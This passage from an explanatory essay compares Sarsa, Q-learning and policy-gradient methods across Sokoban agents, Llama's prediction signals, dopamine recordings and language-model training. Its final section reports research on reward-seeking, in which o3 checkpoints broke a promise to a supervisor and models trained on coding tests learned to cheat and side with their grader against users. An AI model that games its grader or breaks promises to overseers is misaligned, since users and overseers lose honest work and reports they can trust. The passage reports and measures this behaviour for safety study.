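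Brains may contain something similar. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a later proposal by Wang and colleagues that slow learning trains the prefrontal cortex to run a faster learning procedure in its ongoing activity. The review also reports a 2023 finding about the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. In a task where the better choice occasionally reversed, learning across sessions relied on changes to the connections between neurons in this region, while learning within a session relied on its ongoing activity.

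### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a Sokoban agent that had no built-in model of the game. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied another network with the same design. Both teams followed the training set-up Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each network outputs a policy and a state value, as in an actor–critic learner, and performs several rounds of computation before each move.

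Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". The labels came from what the agent went on to do. Probes that read the activations for a single square did far better than probes that received the raw board. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans they decoded from its activations became more accurate during the wait.

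They then tested whether the agent used these plans. In 200 levels, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally took the short route. The researchers used directions the probes had learned to alter the agent's activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. As a control, they repeated this with random directions. The table gives the percentage of levels the agent then solved by the long route.

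| Change to the activations | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, learned directions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, learned directions | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Taufeeque and colleagues found the plans without probes. The network's memory consisted of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board, and 59 of these stored future paths. A high number on a square meant that the agent or a box would later move from there in that channel's direction. Erasing what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

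Some of the network's weights extend these paths forwards from a box, and others extend them backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it so that another can form. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They found similar channels and weights in four other networks they had trained separately.

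An agent can therefore learn to represent a long sequence of good future actions, and to act on it, without a maximising training target. The plans describe what the agent will do, which in a skilled player is close to the best it could do. They don't show that the agent is pursuing reward, because they run from boxes to targets, and putting boxes on targets is also how it earns reward. Sokoban has the same ambiguity as a corridor where the coin is always at the end.

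### Prediction errors in a language model

Signals resembling temporal-difference errors can also appear in a network not trained by reinforcement learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied Llama 3 70B, which they describe as trained only to predict the next piece of text. They gave it a written record of earlier attempts at a small game and had it choose the next moves. Its weights didn't change, so any learning happened while it processed the record.

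The game was a version of the two-step task with fixed rewards and no chance transitions. Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again for points. The researchers picked the moves at random for the first seven of 30 episodes, and Llama often found the best policy in the rest. They compared three models of its choices, where a lower score means a better fit. A Q-learning model scored 2,729, a version that ignored later rewards scored 2,864, and a model that only repeated past choices scored 5,745.

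The Q-learning model fit Llama's choices slightly better than the short-sighted model did. If the scores cover the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself over 100 runs, the Q-learning model gave a typical choice a probability of about 55%, compared with about 54% for the short-sighted model and 50% for guessing.

The researchers trained *sparse autoencoders*, networks that re-describe activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. One feature in a layer halfway through Llama had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's temporal-difference error, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in that error. Setting this feature to zero made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Setting the least correlated feature in the same layer to zero did not make Llama's choices less like a Q-learner's. This is a fairly weak control, because a feature unrelated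 to the error may have little effect on how Llama plays this game.

The experiment doesn't test whether Llama's signal involves a maximum, because Demircan and colleagues used Q-learning's target in their reference model and didn't compare it with Sarsa's. Suppose the apple leads to a choice between 9 points and 3, the current estimate for going to the apple is 5, and γ is 0.99, as in their model. If the next choice earns 3, the Q-learning error is 0.99 × 9 − 5 = 3.91, while the Sarsa error is 0.99 × 3 − 5 = −2.03. The random moves in the early episodes would have included many such cases, so the same recordings could probably distinguish the two rules.

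In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of separate Q-learning agents in a 5 × 5 grid. It did better when the record contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. Its predictions became significantly less accurate when the researchers turned off four features that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agents' temporal-difference errors. Turning off control features had very little effect. But Llama could track the agents' values to predict their moves without pursuing the reward itself.

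In a third task, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words and predicted the next word. Its features correlated more strongly with a temporal-difference error for predicting later words (0.60) than with surprise at the next word (0.18). Turning off the best-matching feature lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%, where the highest possible accuracy was 25%. A temporal-difference signal can therefore help a network predict a sequence without rewards.

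### Dopamine and the option not taken

Neuroscientists have asked whether the brain's learning signal is closer to that of Sarsa or Q-learning. Many think dopamine neurons in the midbrain signal a reward prediction error, the brain's version of a temporal-difference error. Sarsa and Q-learning predict different signals when an animal is offered a better and a worse option and is about to take the worse one.

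Suppose a rat that expects no reward gets a choice between a large reward worth 10 and a small one worth 2. If we ignore discounting, the prediction error when the choice appears equals the value that the learning rule gives to the new situation. The table includes V-learning, which averages the values of the available options.

| Rule | Rat about to choose the 10 | Rat about to choose the 2 |
|---|---|---|
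| Sarsa | 10 | 2 |
| Q-learning | 10 | 10 |
| V-learning | 6 | 6 |

Sarsa and Q-learning can be told apart only on trials in which the rat takes the smaller reward, which a well-trained rat rarely does. Even then, both rules predict the same signal if the rat wrongly expects the smaller reward to be larger, because the option it chose is also the one it values most. The timing of the signal matters too, because a response that comes before the rat has decided can't depend on its decision.

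In 2006, Genela Morris and colleagues reported in *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action* that the dopamine signal matched the value of the action the animal was about to take, as Sarsa predicts. A year later, Matthew Roesch and colleagues reported that in rats choosing between rewards of different sizes or delays, dopamine neurons "encode the better option", which they interpreted as closer to Q-learning.

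Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013), in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, point out that both studies had compared the rules with the recordings only qualitatively. They simulated Sarsa, Q-learning and V-learning on the task from the 2007 study and fitted the simulations to the rats' behaviour. The simulated prediction errors settled quickly, which didn't match the recordings. The dopamine signal seemed to change on a different schedule from the rats' choices.

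A value estimate fitted the recordings better than a prediction error. But it couldn't explain why dopamine activity fell when an expected reward failed to arrive, or why the response to rewards weakened over a session. Bellot and colleagues suggest that the neurons may carry both value estimates and prediction errors. If so, a strong response to the better option is weaker evidence for Q-learning, because part of that response may be a value estimate rather than an error that trains later choices.

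Later recordings in mice don't settle whether the dopamine signal follows Sarsa or Q-learning. *Reward prediction error does not explain movement selectivity in DMS-projecting dopamine neurons* describes mice choosing between two levers, one with a 70% chance of reward and the other with a 10% chance, with the probabilities swapping from time to time. The signal followed the value of the lever the mouse chose, not that of the lever on the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. This is consistent with Sarsa, but the comparison doesn't rule out Q-learning, which would predict the same signal whenever the mouse chose the lever it valued more.

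In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal phasic and ramping reward prediction error*, Farrell, Lak and Saleem (2022) recorded dopamine activity while mice learned to find a reward in a virtual corridor. A Q-learning model that also inferred the mouse's position reproduced both the short bursts and the gradual rise before the reward. The model predicted that a rise would precede better performance, and the data confirmed this. But Sarsa and Q-learning give the same errors whenever an animal's next action is the one it values most, so a good fit to Q-learning doesn't by itself show that the brain learns from the maximum value over possible next actions.

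### What a comparison of the two rules would need

At least one study, *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), compares a Q-network agent (DQN) with two policy-gradient agents (PPO) and two agents that use curiosity to explore. It maps which parts of the screen influence each agent and analyses their internal representations. Bush and colleagues avoided such maps because they can depend on subjective interpretation. The agents also differ in how they explore and what motivates them, as well as in their learning rules, so a difference between DQN and the others needn't come from the maximum in Q-learning's update.

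So far, this evidence gives no good reason to think that a maximising target produces a distinctive representation of reward-maximising behaviour. The clearest representation of future actions was found in a network trained by an actor–critic method, and the frozen network that adapted to changing rewards was trained the same way. The dopamine recordings are relevant to whether animals learn from a maximising target, but their results conflict, and they concern the signal that trains an animal rather than what it pursues.

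A network trained with Q-learning may need to represent future actions less than people expect. The maximum at junction B passes the value of turning left back to "go" at S, but not which turn had that value. The network can output the correct 9 for "go" without representing which turn earns the reward, because it only has to choose a turn at B.

Researchers could test this by training two identical networks on the log of trips through the junction, one with Sarsa's target and one with Q-learning's. The networks would learn different values for "go" because their targets differ, so this difference wouldn't show how they compute those values. The researchers would then find the activations in the Q-network that represent the reward for turning left, and lower that represented reward while the network evaluates "go" at S. If the value of "go" fell, the network would be computing it from a representation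 of the later choice. If the value stayed at 9, the network would probably have stored it without the plan it depends on.

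## Value-based training of language models

Llama's error signals came from learning to predict text, but companies now train their leading language models further with rewards. A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. For reinforcement learning, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so the transitions are not random. The reward usually comes at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a maths problem or a second model trained on human preferences scores the reply.

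A language model outputs a number called a *logit* for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The model is therefore a policy before any reinforcement learning starts, so a policy gradient can train it directly.

### Policy gradients in current practice

Policy-gradient methods dominate, at least in published work. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this for training in mathematical reasoning, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PPO and GRPO as widely used.

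GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model answers each prompt several times, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage:

advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem four times and gets it right once. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, each token of the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each token of the wrong ones has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the whole right answer more likely, including any unnecessary steps. If all four answers are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

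PPO instead trains a value model to predict the return from each token onwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this prediction as a learned baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three drawbacks of a separate value model: it doubles the memory (another 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters), its predictions for half-finished text are often wrong, and it needs many samples to improve. GRPO's group average provides a baseline without a second model. Neither method uses a maximum, since both baselines estimate what the current policy will earn.

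Companies differ in how much they disclose about training. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model R1. The report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, in which a model writes text and learns from the probabilities a teacher model assigns to that text. The report attributes essentially all of the gains to better training tasks and environments rather than new algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that OpenAI's system card for its reasoning model o1 describes large-scale reinforcement learning, but that phrase could cover almost any update rule.

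Training can also reuse a language model's older answers. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a simple off-policy method matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code generation, and needed fewer samples. It leaves off-policy value functions to future work.

### Why a maximum is hard to use on text

A maximum over next tokens is easy to compute because the network already outputs a number for each one, but most of those numbers would be guesses. Suppose 100,000 tokens are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by about 4.4 on average, compared with 0.56 for two tokens. An answer can also be thousands of tokens long, and one-step updates would have to pass the final reward back through all of them.

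Treating a whole reply as a single action removes the long chain of updates, but evaluating every possible reply is infeasible (*Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, 2025). With 100,000 tokens to choose from, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible replies of just 20 tokens. A system can sample a few replies and take the best, but there may be better replies outside the sample.

Pretrained language models are also an awkward starting point for Q-learning. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out, the model is a policy, not a value function. Its logits reflect how well a word fits the sentence, so a logit of 12 for "the" does not predict a reward of 12. Engineers can add value heads, extra output layers that estimate reward, but *Q-SFT* (2024) notes that these layers must be trained from scratch. Yuan and colleagues suspect that researchers have avoided Q-learning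 partly because repeated bootstrapping seems too unstable for such large models.

One of Q-learning's main advantages on poor data is also weaker for text. At the junction, trips from S and C met at B, so taking the maximum let Q-learning combine the start of one trip with the end of another. Two different texts never reach the same state, because the state includes every token so far. A Q-learner can still choose the best of several recorded endings to the same opening, but it can join the opening of one reply to the ending of another only if its network treats the two texts as similar, as it might when two solutions reach the same equation by different routes.

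### Value-based methods for dialogue and reasoning

In 2022, Charlie Snell and colleagues introduced implicit language Q-learning, which applies implicit Q-learning to fixed records of dialogue. Value heads estimate the value of each possible next token and of the text so far. To write a reply, the system starts with the probabilities from a model that imitates the records, then raises the probability of each token whose estimated value is higher than that of the text so far. Starting from the imitating model makes the system unlikely to choose tokens that people would never use in that context, whose estimated values are mostly guesses. *Q-SFT* also addresses dialogue and other multi-turn tasks, but learns its values through supervised fine-tuning.

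Other methods treat the logits as values. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) fits them to soft Q-learning targets, using value estimates from reasoning that the latest model generated. Yuan and colleagues' method, TBRM, needs no separate value estimates.

TBRM penalises the model for straying from a reference model, so its Bellman equation contains a soft maximum over next tokens, as in Schulman and colleagues' equivalence result. Each token has an error, the difference between its logit and its target. TBRM adds up these errors over the whole answer before squaring the total. The soft maximum at each intermediate point appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except the first:

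loss = [V(prompt) + log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) − R/β]²

Here R is the answer's reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, π_ref is the reference model, and V(prompt) is the soft maximum of the logits for the first token.

Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a correct answer has a reward of 1 and β is 0.5. The best policy under the penalty answers correctly 65% of the time, and V(prompt) is then 0.82. The terms in the loss are 0.82 + 1.18 − 2 = 0 for a right answer and 0.82 − 0.82 − 0 = 0 for a wrong one. This policy therefore has zero loss whether right answers make up 1% or 99% of the data, which explains how TBRM can learn from another policy's answers. But if the data contain no right answers, the unchanged reference model with V(prompt) at 0 also has zero loss, so minimising the loss need not improve it.

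Yuan and colleagues prove that TBRM approaches the best penalised policy whatever policy produced the data, provided that the network can represent the solution and some other standard assumptions hold. On six mathematical benchmarks, its average score was 1.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's, which is a small improvement. It also did better than PPO under comparable conditions, with 22.5% less training time and 33% less memory. The model generated its own answers during training, so these results don't show how well TBRM learns from bad data. They also don't show that bootstrapping works on long texts, because the estimates that later tokens would supply have cancelled out.

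*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) tested another value-based method on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The method matched PPO on the training objective, and language-model judges consistently preferred its replies. Brown and colleagues also prove that the method is equivalent, in a specific sense, to a version of PPO, so it is again hard to attribute the results to learning values instead of a policy.

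A broader comparison is less favourable to Q-learning. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms for training a two-billion-parameter language model, trying three values for each of three settings per algorithm. The table gives some of the trained models' win rates against the original model, as scored by a larger model. A method that changed nothing would score about 50%.

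| Method | Summaries | Helpful and harmless replies |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 35% | 42% |
| Path consistency learning | 45% | 45% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |

DQN had the lowest win rate on both tasks, and its win rate was even lower when a smaller model did the scoring. Spangher and colleagues don't explain why. They used only 200 test prompts and estimated the judge's accuracy at 70%. DQN might do better with more tuning or a larger model. Path consistency learning is closely related to TBRM, since it also fits values and a policy together along a sequence of actions, but it also made the model worse. TBRM's success on maths may therefore depend on details of the task and implementation.

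Learned values have recently been more successful when they describe the current policy. Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to write mathematical proofs of up to 50,000 tokens. Their method, AC2, starts from part of an old proof attempt, writes several continuations of up to 10,000 tokens, and uses a critic to estimate the chance of success at the end of each. The policy learns from the differences between these estimates, usually without finishing the proofs. The critic is trained to predict the average of the estimates, so AC2 bootstraps as Q-learning does, but from an average instead of a maximum.

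The critic takes over on a problem only after the model has solved it at least once and the critic's predictions have been accurate enough, both on that problem and in general. When possible, the critic also reads a correct solution. AC2's best score on 60 olympiad-level problems was 20.57%, compared with GRPO's 18.50%, a difference of about one problem. More impressively, AC2 passed GRPO's best score with 2.5 times less computation for generating text. AC2 stopped improving earlier with continuations of 2,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues think a longer passage gives the critic something more meaningful to judge. Longer passages also mean fewer bootstrapping steps, which helped the robots in Park and colleagues' experiments.

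### Reading a language model's logits as optimal values

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of replies in which people have chosen the better one. It makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other, measuring both probabilities against a reference model. Although DPO never computes a Bellman target, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argue in *From r to Q* that the logits of a model trained this way are optimal values.

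Their argument starts from the Boltzmann policy in Schulman and colleagues' equivalence result. If the penalty for straying from the reference model counts as part of Q*, this policy is a softmax of Q*/β, which is also how a language model turns logits into probabilities. We can therefore label the logits Q* and rearrange the Bellman equation to find the reward that would make them optimal:

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V*(s′)

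Here V* is the soft maximum of the values in a state, or 0 once the reply has ended. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model's logits are optimal soft values for *some* reward function.

This claim is weaker than it sounds. The factory robot at the market buys the sandwich nine times in ten. If the reference policy chooses at random and β is 1, this behaviour is optimal for a worker who scores the sandwich 2.2 points above the noodles, but the actual worker scores it 8 points below them. In the same sense, the logits of a language model with random weights are optimal values for some reward that nobody has ever given.

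Preference training makes the claim more informative by choosing logits whose implied reward fits people's choices. This requires several assumptions:

- Each action leads to one predictable state, which is true when a model writes a reply but not when it has to wait for a person or website to respond.
- People choose between replies according to the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a reply depends on how much more total reward it has than the other.
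- "Optimal" includes the penalty for straying from the reference model, so these values don't describe the policy with the highest reward.
- The two replies start from the same prompt, and both are complete.

Even then, preferences don't determine the values completely. As with the lunch robot's preferences, adding a constant to every logit leaves behaviour unchanged. The learned values also depend on which replies people compared. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the method can represent any reward function that fits the preference model, up to changes that leave the best policy the same. But a limited set of comparisons may not identify the right reward function.

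They give some evidence that the implied rewards are meaningful for individual tokens. In a summary of a post about a salary negotiation, they changed the offer from 38,000 to 250,000 and the job from entry level to management. Both errors stood out in the trained model's implied rewards, although people had compared only whole summaries. The paper suggests that this result may be an early sign of stitching, but it is one hand-made example and doesn't involve joining parts of different replies.

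In a second test, Rafailov and colleagues used *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial replies and extends them all. If log-probabilities represent optimal advantages, this amounts to a search for reward. Keeping five partial replies raised the win rate by 10–15%, but keeping more produced much longer summaries and lowered it. The researchers interpret the decline as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect learned reward.

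This way of reading logits applies equally to a model trained with PPO or GRPO, so it can't show that value-based training gives a model a different kind of knowledge. It also doesn't show what a model pursues. The paper itself says that DPO doesn't train a policy to maximise reward.

### Measuring whether a model aims at its grader

The corridor example called for a test that tells an agent about a new source of reward without rewarding it for using that source. Language models can learn about such a source from text. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this to test whether models behave differently depending on what they learn their grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.

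The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Neither set described how a model had behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If a model follows the grader, each copy should behave the way its documents said the grader prefers.

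The method was applied to checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
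|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as after reading that the grader rewards completion. This rate changed substantially only after it read that the grader rewards honesty. The late model could therefore behave honestly, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed about the grader.

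Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law grew during training. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the later checkpoints weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general. But the increase was less clear in two of the four main sets of tasks, and all the results come from a single training run.

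The researchers also tested two models that had learned to cheat when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them with rewards for passing coding tests. In simple coding tasks, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 15 and 2 points. The invented documents didn't mention the methods of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than specific ways to cheat. This supports Finnveden's suggestion that predicting what a grader will reward could be simpler than learning a separate habit for every task.

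These experiments measure whether a model acts on its beliefs about the grader, but not why it does so. A model could seek a high score for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Fine-tuning on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways.

Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic system card reporting internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of grading in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned it. In Claude Fable 5, steering the activations against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which shows that the representation was affecting what the model did.

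The study describes the reward hackers' training as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which specifies where the reward comes from but not the update rule. The o3 run may well have used a policy gradient, since policy gradients are common in published work. If so, a model can come to aim at its grader without learning from a maximising target. Højmark and colleagues didn't compare training algorithms, so their results can't show whether Q-learning would make a model more or less likely to aim at its grader.
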